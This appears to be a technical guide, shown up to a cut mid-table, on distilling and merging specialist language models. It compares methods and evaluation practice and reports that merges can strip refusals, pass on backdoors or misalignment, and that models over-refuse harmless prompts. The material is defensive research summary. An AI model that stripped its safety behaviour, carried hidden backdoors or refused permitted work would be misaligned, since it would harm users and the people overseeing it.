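The simplest form of distillation resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning, except that specialist models generate the answers. Each specialist answers prompts from its own domain, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the developer trains the shared starting model on the rest with SFT. The developer can reuse the same answers in every later training run.

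The student trains only on text that the specialists wrote. If it later makes a mistake that they never made, it has to continue from a situation that its training did not cover, and it may make more mistakes. Researchers call this *exposure bias*. It should matter most in long tasks, because a student with a 2% chance of entering a situation outside its training at each step has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 steps.

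### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by training the student on its own answers. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version with several teachers:

1. Start the student from the same SFT model as the specialists, whose weights stay fixed.
2. Draw a batch of prompts from all domains.
3. Have the student write an answer to each prompt.
4. Send each answer to the specialist for that domain, which computes how likely it would have been to write each token.
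5. Update the student to bring its token probabilities closer to the specialist's, then repeat from the second step.

With $\pi$ for the student and $\pi_d$ for the specialist in the prompt's domain, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_d(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

This is the backward KL divergence, usually called reverse KL in work on distillation. SFT on a specialist's unfiltered answers minimizes the forward KL divergence.

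Suppose at some point in an answer the student gives each of two tokens a 50% chance, while the specialist gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.51 nats. A developer can compute it from the specialist's full distribution, from its most likely tokens, or from only the token that the student sampled. In the last case, $\log(\pi_d/\pi)$ is the token's advantage in an ordinary policy-gradient update. This advantage is +0.59 if the student sampled the first token and −1.61 if it sampled the second.

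The method needs no reward during distillation, and it gives the student a target at every token instead of one score per answer. The specialist processes each answer in a single forward pass, so most of the compute goes to generating the student's answers.

### What developers used in 2026

On-policy distillation from several teachers became common in large open-weight models during 2026, though some developers chose SFT:

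- *MiMo-V2-Flash*, Xiaomi's model with 309 billion parameters, learned by on-policy distillation from specialists in mathematics, code, instruction following, software engineering and tool use.
- *DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra* used the same general method, according to Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. The details differ. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay, Don't Resample*, describe Kimi K3 as using the sampled token and DeepSeek-V4 as using the full vocabulary. GLM-5 used distillation as a last stage to repair losses from earlier ones, according to *ACLArena*. Nemotron 3 Ultra added an earlier checkpoint of the student as a teacher for areas that no specialist covered, as Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, describe.
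- *MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash* used SFT on the specialists' answers, according to Xie and colleagues. For MAI-Thinking-1, *ACLArena* adds that Microsoft followed this with a light reinforcement-learning stage for safety, style and unnecessary refusals.
- *Rio 3.5 Open*, with 397 billion parameters, came from merging two existing models and then distilling on-policy from a stronger teacher, according to the model documentation that *ACLArena* cites.

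Ma and colleagues, several of whom work at Xiaomi, publish first-hand results for MiMo-V2-Flash. The distilled model beat the relevant teacher on five of seven tests, and its largest shortfall was 2.2 points, on instruction following. They don't compare it with a merged or SFT-trained model of the same size, so the results show that on-policy distillation works at that scale, but not that a method using less compute would have failed.

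### A comparison that favors on-policy distillation

Ma and colleagues compared the methods directly on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They trained three specialists from one SFT model with GRPO and measured how much of each specialist's gain a combined model recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{combined}} - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{specialist}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

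A value of 0 means no improvement over the SFT model, and 1 means that the combined model matches the specialist.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of weights | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Sequential training | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SFT on specialists' answers | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
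| Joint reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

On-policy distillation had the best average and the most even results, but its lead was small. In software engineering, it scored 50.4% against 48.8% for both joint training and task arithmetic, a difference of eight problems out of 500 in a single evaluation.

The plain average recovered only about a third of the three specialists' gains. Dilution alone would produce that result, so it doesn't show that the specialists conflict.

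On-policy distillation also learned quickly, reaching roughly its final level on instruction following and software engineering within 25,000 to 30,000 answers per domain, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000. But each specialist had already trained on at least 150,000 answers, so the complete procedure used more answers than joint training.

In a second round, Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the distilled model and distilled again, which raised the average recovery from 0.94 to 0.99.

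### A comparison that finds little difference

Xie and colleagues at Apple suspected that earlier comparisons had used weak baselines. They tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of three specialists, all trained with reinforcement learning. The *mixed* set covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The *agent* set covered database queries, household tasks in a text-based world and online shopping. They tuned the learning rate separately for each distillation method and kept only correct or successful answers for SFT.

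The table shows the percentage of the specialists' gains that each method recovered. These figures pool gains across benchmarks, so they aren't exactly comparable with Ma and colleagues' averages.

| Model and specialists | Joint training | Best merge | SFT | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, mixed | 92.3 | 86.2 | 94.7 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, agents | 101.9 | 88.3 | 98.3 | 96.8 |
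| Ministral 3 3B, mixed | 93.2 | 99.7 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Ministral 3 3B, agents | 92.7 | 77.6 | 95.1 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, mixed | 103.5 | 101.8 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, agents | 102.6 | 86.8 | 96.4 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, mixed | 102.3 | 98.9 | 98.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, agents | 100.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

SFT averages 97.0% and on-policy distillation 97.4%. Two other variants, one matching the specialists' full distributions on their own answers and the other a hybrid, give similar results. Joint training has the highest average, at 98.6%. Merging averages 92.3%, with 96.6% for the mixed set and 87.9% for the agents, whose skills overlap more.

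On abilities outside the specialists' domains, scores fell by an average of 1.1 points after joint training, 2.5 after on-policy distillation, 2.7 after merging and 3.6 after SFT. On-policy distillation thus preserved these abilities slightly better than SFT, but worse than joint training.

Compute use differed much more. For the 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation took 383 GPU-hours on the mixed set and 416 on the agents, against 26 and 18 for SFT, or 14.8 and 23.1 times as much. These ratios exclude the 14 and 45 GPU-hours needed to generate the specialists' answers. Counting those hours toward a single SFT run lowers the ratios to about 10 and 7, but they rise again when several runs share the same answers.

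Generating the student's text took 86.5% to 96% of the time in each on-policy step, and scoring by the specialist teachers took at most 2.6%. Faster generation would therefore shorten each step much more than smaller teachers would.

### Why the two studies disagree

Plain averaging looks poor in one study and merging looks good in the other because the merging coefficients differ. Xie and colleagues also found that equal weights performed poorly. On validation data, giving each 8-billion-parameter specialist a weight of one third recovered 54% of the gains on the mixed set and 50% on the agents, while tuned merges recovered slightly more than 100% on both.

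Small changes to the coefficients can also badly damage the merged model. With the other two coefficients fixed at 0.7, raising the mathematics coefficient from 1.3 to 1.6 lowered the recovery of mathematics from 83% to −118%. Xie and colleagues tried as many as 64 settings for one model. Ma and colleagues don't report their task-arithmetic coefficients. A longer search might have raised their result of 0.86, but nobody has tested this.

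SFT's performance also depends heavily on tuning. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate alone changed its validation score by up to 11.3 points, and removing incorrect answers raised its recovery by 6.5 to 7 points. They then repeated four published comparisons with stronger SFT baselines. The table shows how far on-policy distillation led SFT.

| Comparison | Published lead | Lead after retuning |
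|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Part of the TCOD gap came from data formatting. By default, the software trained the student only on the last message of each conversation, whereas Xie and colleagues trained it on every action. On-policy distillation kept a small lead in all four cases. In three of them, the team tuned settings on the benchmarks it reported, so the final scores may be optimistic. The team did not repeat Ma and colleagues' experiment, so it is still a conjecture that better SFT would close the gap there.

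Model size is a weaker explanation. In Xie and colleagues' tests, merging recovered an average of 87% with Qwen3 1.7B and 99% with Qwen3 8B. If that trend continued, merging should have done better in Ma and colleagues' larger model, but it did worse.

The tasks may matter more. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, SFT fully matched the instruction-following specialist but recovered only 65% of the gain on software problems, which ran for up to 50 turns. Exposure bias would produce this pattern, but so could poor tuning or too few successful answers.

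Xie and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why exposure bias need not be serious. If $L$ is the forward KL divergence between specialist and student, summed over a whole answer, their success rates differ by at most $\sqrt{L/2}$. A total of 0.02 nats limits the difference to 10 percentage points. But an error of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 2,000 tokens, which raises the limit to 100 points. For long answers, SFT could therefore still match on-policy distillation, but the theorem doesn't show that this is likely.

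### Specialists that have drifted apart

Both studies used specialists that differed little from their starting model, because reinforcement learning changes a model less than SFT does. Liang and colleagues at Kuaishou tested harder cases. They trained six specialists from an internal version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, using large-scale SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

SFT on the specialists' answers recovered only 10.7% of their average gain, the best merge 42.3%, and basic on-policy distillation 30.0%. The team's own recipe recovered 97.0%. It starts from an average of the original model and all six specialists, then makes several changes to on-policy distillation:

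- It selects prompts that a specialist solves and the original model fails, and returns to prompts that the student still gets wrong.
- It gives every specialist equal weight in the loss. Averaging over all tokens instead gives the most weight to domains with long answers, and it lowered recovery by 30.6 percentage points.
- It uses a frozen copy of the merged starting model as an extra teacher, on prompts that the original model already solved. Without this teacher, recovery fell by 30.5 points.
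- It ends with a brief second merge and distillation for any skill that still lags.

The comparison probably understates how well the simpler methods perform. Every trained baseline used the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, whereas the best rates for SFT in Xie and colleagues' experiments were 2 to 20 times as high. The specialists also improved on the original model by only 3.6 points on average, so each 10% of recovery corresponds to about a third of a point. Four of the six skills could be measured only with the company's internal tests.

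On-policy distillation still has trouble when the teacher is too distant from the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a stronger model from outside the training line, the student's score on the 2026 AIME fell from a starting 54.5 to 51.6. It fell to 0.4 when training used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. A teacher that is better at mathematics can still give poor guidance on text it would rarely generate.

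Compared with on-policy distillation, SFT tolerates a teacher less similar to the student but can reduce performance more outside the training domains. When Xie and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter agent specialists to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter student, SFT recovered 99% of the gain and on-policy distillation 73%. Scores outside the training domains fell by 14.8 points after SFT and 3.3 after on-policy distillation.

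### Merging before distillation

A merged model can be the starting point for distillation rather than the final model. It already contains part of each specialist's training, so its answers are closer to what the specialists would write, and distillation can focus on what the merge lost.

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, starting from the merged model instead of the original raised recovery after the main distillation stage from 71.4% to 91.3%. They measured how close the student was to the specialist by the overlap between their 32 most likely next tokens. Merging raised this overlap from 69% to 75% for general reasoning, where it was lowest.

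In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this starting point in more detail. They used five specialist models for images and text, all derived from one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and averaged scores on 19 benchmarks across five domains. A model that matched the best specialist in every domain would have scored 70.9.

| Starting point | Before distillation | After 50 updates |
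|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| Joint SFT on all domains | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Strongest single specialist | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Merge with equal weights | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Merge with tuned weights | 68.5 | 69.8 |

The original model needed 200 updates to reach 67.7, about where the equal-weight merge started. Fifty updates from the merge took 89 GPU-hours and closed two thirds of its remaining gap. Tuning the merging coefficients raised the merge's starting score but not its final score, so a developer who plans to distill afterward can skip that compute-intensive search.

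The merged model scored 68.6 when trained on fixed answers from the specialists instead of its own, so on-policy answers contributed 1.2 of the 2.2 points gained.

Chang and colleagues got good results while averaging the loss over all tokens, a choice that badly hurt Liang and colleagues' results. The two teams used different specialists and prompts, and either could explain the discrepancy. Both teams found that using the specialist's probabilities for many tokens worked clearly better than using only the sampled token, although Ma and colleagues had found no such advantage with specialists close to the student.

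### Replaying the specialists' training

On-policy distillation for agents has to run live environments such as databases, search tools and software sandboxes throughout training. Xie and colleagues' hybrid avoids this by having the student write each next action given a recorded history from the specialist. The hybrid saved little compute on the agent set, taking 356 GPU-hours instead of 416, because generating text still used the most compute.

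Yue and colleagues train the student on logs of the answers, rewards and token probabilities from each specialist's reinforcement-learning run, so they need neither new generation nor live environments. At each step, the student learns from the batches the specialists produced at that step. Each update combines a policy-gradient term from the logged rewards with a KL term that pulls the student toward the finished specialist. Because the student starts from the same model as the specialists and follows the same order, it stays close to the policies that produced the logged answers.

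They tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model with specialists in mathematics with code execution, search, and database queries.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 28.2 |
| Plain average of weights | 46.1 |
| Joint training with GRPO | 52.5 |
| TIES merge | 56.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 58.1 |
| Replay of training logs | 58.6 |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 59.3 |

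Replay took 9 hours on eight GPUs, against 29 for the version of on-policy distillation that the team timed. Its half-point lead is small, but it matched the slower method in about a third of the time. TIES recovered 92% of the specialists' gain, close to Xie and colleagues' average for tuned merges. The low score for joint training is less informative, because that run used only three eighths as many answers as the specialists did together.

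Plain SFT on the logged answers scored 57.5 with the steps in their original order and 53.7 with the steps shuffled. Replay also avoided a problem with the search specialist, which reached its turn limit in about 60% of its attempts. The student trained by on-policy distillation reached its limit in 80%.

### Skills beyond the training prompts

Recovery scores measure the skills the specialists practiced. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines harder problems and tasks that need two skills at once.

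In mathematics experiments with Qwen3 8B, students distilled from single specialists reached 97% of the specialists' scores on easier tests. On harder competition problems, these students scored 8.6 points below the original model, while the specialists scored 11.4 points below it. Students distilled from several teachers lost 11.2 points, compared with 15.7 after joint training.

These averages make the loss look more general than it is. The team counted a test as outside the training range if any specialist scored at or below 97% of the original model's score, so it selected tests on which a specialist had done relatively badly. A further experiment gives more convincing evidence of a loss. When the training prompts were narrow, a student trained from a 32-billion-parameter teacher scored 3 points below the original model on the harder tests, even though the teacher generally outperformed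 the original model.

Distilled students also had difficulty combining skills. A student that learned coding and long-document reading from separate teachers improved on tests of each skill, but on coding tasks with long inputs, it did about as well as the original model and worse than both teachers. Across three such pairs of skills, distilled students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks.

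Wang and colleagues eliminated the forgetting by using both a stronger teacher and broader training data. Mixing in examples that preserve the original model's behavior also improved scores on five of eight harder tests, with little loss on the easier ones.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on how much compute is available, how much the specialists' skills overlap, and whether training can use live environments.

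| Situation | Method to try first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very little compute, different skills, specialists close to their starting model | Tuned merge | Recovered 97% on average in Xie and colleagues' mixed set |
| A few GPU-hours for each specialist | Yang and colleagues' layer-by-layer merge | Uses the specialists' answers but needs no training |
| Overlapping skills or a small model | SFT on correct answers | More reliable than merging and far cheaper than on-policy distillation |
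| Live environments are slow or unavailable | SFT, or replay if complete training logs exist | Neither runs an environment during distillation |
| Specialists far from their starting model | Equal-weight merge, then on-policy distillation | The merge brings the student closer to its teachers |
| No specialists yet, and stable rewards in every domain | Joint reinforcement learning | Avoids a separate combining stage |
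| A larger teacher and a smaller student | SFT for the target skill, on-policy distillation to protect others | Their weights don't correspond, so merging is impossible |

A developer who already has specialists can start with a merge in almost every case, because merging takes only minutes of processor time and the result is a useful starting point even if it falls short. The next step is SFT on only correct answers, with its own learning-rate search. On-policy distillation is worth the extra compute when a well-tuned SFT model still performs worse than the specialists, especially on long tasks where the student has to recover from its own mistakes. With any method, the training prompts should include tasks that combine the specialists' skills if users will ask for them.

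## Testing what each stage added and what it damaged

Company reports rarely include the ablations that would show what each stage contributed. A developer with saved checkpoints can run them, and so can an outside auditor if the developer releases the model after each stage. The same experiments can reveal damage to a model's refusals and to the variety of its answers, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure.

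### Why before-and-after scores mislead

Subtracting the score before a stage from the score after it is a reliable way to credit the stage only if it would have added the same amount whatever the other stages were.

Suppose a pipeline starts with SFT and has three optional stages: best-of-N training, PPO, and a merge of several runs. Including or omitting each one gives eight versions. The table shows made-up win rates against a fixed opponent.

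| Training before the merge | Without merging | With merging |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50 | 51 |
| SFT and best-of-N training | 56 | 57 |
| SFT and PPO | 58 | 62 |
| SFT, best-of-N training and PPO | 60 | 63 |

In the full pipeline, the score rises from 50 to 56 after best-of-N training, to 60 after PPO and to 63 after merging. Although best-of-N training adds 6 points at its own stage, the pipeline with only PPO and merging still scores 62, because PPO would have produced most of the same improvement by itself. Merging, by contrast, adds more with PPO (3 or 4 points) than without it (1 point), so a developer who tried it only on SFT models would probably have given it up.

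With all eight results, a developer can calculate each stage's Shapley value, which is its average effect over the six orders in which the three stages could be added. Here the values are 3.7 points for best-of-N training, 7.2 for PPO and 2.2 for merging, which add up to the total gain of 13, apart from rounding. The averages don't show how the stages interact, so the developer should publish the eight scores as well.

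Such interactions occur in real pipelines. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the same reinforcement-learning method made Olmo 3 Think's answers slightly more varied and Olmo 3 Instruct's less varied. The two models had earlier been trained on different SFT and DPO data.

### Making the pipelines comparable

A pipeline with more stages usually takes more compute, and the extra training alone may improve it. Each of the eight pipelines should therefore use the same total compute, including what goes into generating rejected samples, reward-model scoring and every run that contributes to a merge. A pipeline without PPO can use the compute it saves for further rounds of selection or more SFT. It also needs its own hyperparameter search, because a poorly tuned baseline makes the added stage look better than it is.

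Stages that optimize a reward should also be compared at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because a policy that has moved further often has both a higher reward and more side effects. The developer can save checkpoints during training, measure each one's divergence on its own answers, and compare quality at, for example, 5, 10 and 20 nats. Since PPO moves much further in KL than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimization, the developer should also compare the two methods at their best held-out quality.

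The evaluator should share neither pretraining nor preference data with the reward model, because reward models with common pretraining overrate many of the same answers. Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 language models each answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers to any of the prompts. Reward models and language-model judges also matched human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about. For open-ended prompts, several people should therefore rate a sample of the answers.

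The evaluation needs testing before anyone relies on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. If the evaluation finds a difference, something is wrong with it. A positive control checks that the evaluation detects a change known to be real.

Eight full runs are too expensive for most large models. A developer can do all eight on a smaller model, or train only four pipelines at full size: the complete one and three that each omit one stage. Comparing these four shows what the pipeline would lose without each stage, but not how well any stage works without the other two.

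### How much of a gain is noise

Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly. Treating the questions as a random sample from a larger set, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{500}} = 1.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

If another model has a similar score on a separate sample of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.8^2+1.8^2}$, or 2.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points either way. A one-point gain is five questions, and two equally good models would show a gain at least that large about a third of the time. The interval around a one-point gain would just exclude zero with about 12,300 questions per model.

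Testing both models on the same questions helps, because they tend to find the same questions hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the standard error from the differences on individual questions. In terms of the two models' separate standard errors and the correlation $\rho$ between their scores, it is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

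With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.5 points to 1.8. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this is typical. The paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score.

Two versions of one model may agree much more often than that. Suppose the new version gets 15 questions right that the old one got wrong, and 10 wrong that the old one got right. The gain is still one point, and the standard error is now about $\sqrt{15+10}/500$, or 1.0 point. The evidence for a one-point gain is strongest when the versions differ on only five questions and the new one gets all five right. But two equally good models that differed on five questions would split 5–0 one way or the other one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. With one answer to each of 500 questions,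 a one-point gain therefore can't pass the usual 5% test.

Collecting several answers to each question reduces the noise further. Part of the noise comes from which questions are in the test, and part from the model answering the same question differently each time. Repeated answers reduce only the second part, but Wang found that it is usually the larger one. If its standard deviation is twice that of the question noise, averaging eight answers per question lowers a paired standard error of 1.8 points to about 1.0.

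In an example from Wang that closely resembles testing a training stage, two training runs started from the same checkpoint and were tested on the same 500 software-engineering problems. An unpaired analysis couldn't distinguish them. A paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging the results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5.

Several common practices make results look more certain than they are:

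- *Treating related questions as independent.* One multilingual mathematics test has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages. Miller found that accounting for this nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.
- *Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers.* A model that would be right 60% of the time may then be right every time, and one that would be right 40% of the time may always be wrong. The noise moves from the answers to the questions, where repeated sampling can't reduce it.
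- *Testing many benchmarks and reporting the gains.* With 20 independent benchmarks and no real change, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 64%.
- *Training each pipeline only once.* More questions make the score of one run more precise, but they don't show how much another random seed would have changed it.

Claims that a stage did no damage need the same care. If a score falls by 0.2 points with a standard error of 1.8, the true loss could be more than 3 points. The developer should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

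### Safety after merging

A merged model can keep its specialists' skills but lose its refusals. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found that when aligned models are merged with a misaligned one, popular merging methods pass on its misalignment along with its expertise. They propose treating safety as another skill to preserve, by generating synthetic safety and domain-specific examples and using both to optimize the merge.

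The remedy makes sense because a merging formula based only on model weights doesn't account for which changes matter for safety. If a model specialized in mathematics has stopped refusing harmful requests, a developer who chooses merging coefficients by mathematics scores may give that model a large coefficient.

A newer experiment shows that a merge can also damage one safety skill while preserving another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two specialists from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. One learned to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and the other learned to refuse jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. The researchers then merged the two specialists with equal weights.

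| Model | Harm ratings correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Harm-rating specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

A developer who tested only jailbreaks would have judged every merge a success. The damage those tests would have missed probably came from the difference in size between the two specialists' changes, since their task vectors were almost perpendicular. The refusal specialist was trained on about 262,000 examples and the harm-rating specialist on about 9,000, and the refusal task vector was four to five times as long in each layer. Where the two specialists had changed a weight in opposite directions, TIES kept the refusal specialist's direction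 73.5% of the time.

Unequal training data only partly explains these results. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples, the plain average still rated only 10.5% of prompts correctly and refused just 58.8% of jailbreaks. DARE with TIES now favored rating instead, with 20.0% of ratings correct and 29.2% of jailbreaks refused.

The ratings may also exaggerate the loss of knowledge. Guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time if the levels were equally common, so scores near zero suggest that the models often failed to give a rating. Requiring each model to choose one of the four levels would show whether it could no longer recognize harm or had only stopped reporting it. The experiment also used one small model and only equal weights.

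Merging an aligned model with an earlier checkpoint, the usual remedy for an alignment tax, carries a similar risk. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with their pretrained versions. As the pretrained model's share grew, the merged models became less safe on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, approaching the pretrained model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which is already public. That doesn't follow, because a merged model can score outside the range of the two original models. It may also follow instructions much better than the pretrained model, which would make any harmful answer more useful.

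Merging can also restore safety. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, report that interpolating between the weight changes of a domain specialist and those of an aligned model made the specialist safer while preserving its usefulness. Conversely, the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting a safety task vector can turn a safety-tuned model into an unaligned one. It also describes merges that passed on backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers) or helped an attacker extract personal information. Ordinary safety prompts would probably not trigger a backdoor, so developers who merge other people's checkpoints also have to consider where they came from.

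After any merge, the developer should run the same safety tests on the merged model, each of its parents and the model the parents started from. The tests need both harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful prompts alone.

### Over-refusal and under-refusal in Command A

Cohere gives one of the more detailed accounts of how different stages affect refusals. Its safety team divided the training data into prompts that Command A should refuse and prompts that it should answer, so the team could adjust the two separately. The prompts to answer included factual questions about sensitive topics and harmless requests worded like dangerous ones.

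SFT was more efficient at making the model safer, while offline preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal. The safety specialist's preference stage therefore gave equal weight to an SFT loss on safe answers and a preference loss on pairs that favored helpful ones. Cohere saw the same pattern in models with 8 billion and 111 billion parameters, though the larger models overfitted more easily.

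The table compares the finished model with its predecessor (Command R+ Refresh) and two competitors. XSTest is a public test of over-refusal, and the last column uses Cohere's own test.

| Model | Safe answers to risky prompts | Wrongly refused, XSTest | Wrongly refused, internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ Refresh | 30.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Command A | 70.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.4% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
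| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Command A was much safer than its predecessor, but the two over-refusal tests gave conflicting results on whether it wrongly refused more prompts. Cohere built the internal test from prompts that had caused trouble for the older model, so that test should have favored Command A. Qwen 2.5 was about as safe as Command A and wrongly refused fewer prompts, especially on the internal test, where its rate was about a sixth of Command A's. In direct comparisons, a panel of language models preferred Command A's answers to Qwen's, but the panel chose the better-written answer when both were equally safe, so these results measure quality as well as safety.

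Cohere credits the final polishing phase with the biggest effect on safety but gives no safety scores from before and after that phase. It does report how often people preferred each version to GPT-4o, counting ties as half a win.

| Prompts | Before polishing | After polishing | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (350) | 43.2% | 50.4% | 1.9 |
| Reasoning (150) | 41.4% | 51.4% | 1.7 |
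| Code (300) | 30.0% | 46.8% | 4.3 |

The last column treats the two evaluations as independent and ignores ties. Both evaluations presumably used the same prompts, so a paired analysis would probably make the first two gains clearer. The largest gain was in code, the domain that merging had preserved worst, so polishing may have been repairing damage from the merge. If so, an unmerged model would have gained less from polishing. The scores also combine the effects of best-of-N training, offline preference training and online reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from them which of the three mattered most.

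If the last phase affects safety most, safety tests of the specialist or the merged model can't replace tests of the finished one. The developer should still test every stage, because otherwise they couldn't tell which stage caused a failure in the finished model.

### Loss of answer diversity

Selection can make answers less varied even when the reward model scores them almost equally. Suppose a model writes two equally good kinds of story, each half the time, and the reward model always scores the first kind very slightly higher. Best-of-4 returns the second kind only when all four samples are of that kind, which happens 6% of the time. If the model is then trained to match the best-of-4 output distribution exactly, a second round of best-of-4 returns the second kind about once in 65,000 tries. A win rate wouldn't show this loss of variety, because the stories are as good as before.

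*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured the loss of diversity at each stage in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 family. It sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table shows the changes as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity. Post-training for the RL-Zero models used only reinforcement learning.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
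|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed the most diversity, and the training data seem to matter a great deal. Think's SFT data came from only two teacher models. Instruct's SFT continued from Think's checkpoint with more varied sources and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't restore diversity, so the loss lies in the weights rather than the answer format.

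Some of this loss is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also produces less variety in its wrong answers. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, the team measured diversity again using only correct answers. On a test of instruction following, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was a loss of variety among correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained.

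In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models beat the pretrained model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the diversity of their stories fell by 63%. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity but won only about half of its comparisons, so its stories improved little or not at all. Its high diversity figure in the table is therefore not evidence that skipping SFT is better.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that every stage reduced diversity in OLMo 2. It used preregistered tests to compare the pretrained model with its SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions on two sets of prompts. Olmo 3's Think model showed a different pattern, which may be due to the training data or to Think having so little diversity left to lose before reinforcement learning.

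Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of a model's answers to questions it hasn't solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that diversity fell more on those questions than on average. With the same number of samples, the trained policy eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the original model did. Less varied answers give best-of-N fewer alternatives to choose from, so a developer who plans to select answers at serving time should test the policy with as many samples as the product will use.

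Comparing a model only with other assistants can hide a loss of diversity. Jiang and colleagues found that one model's answers to the same open-ended prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river". A better baseline is the model's own pretrained checkpoint, sampled with the same prompts, temperature and number of samples.

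### A checklist of symptoms

Several stages can cause the same symptom, so the middle column of the table lists only the stage to suspect first. Before using the table, the developer should confirm that the symptom appears in a paired comparison with several answers per question.

| Symptom | Stage to suspect first | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score rises while held-out quality stalls or falls | Best-of-N or reinforcement learning | Plot both scores against N or KL, then rerun with a smaller N or an earlier stopping point |
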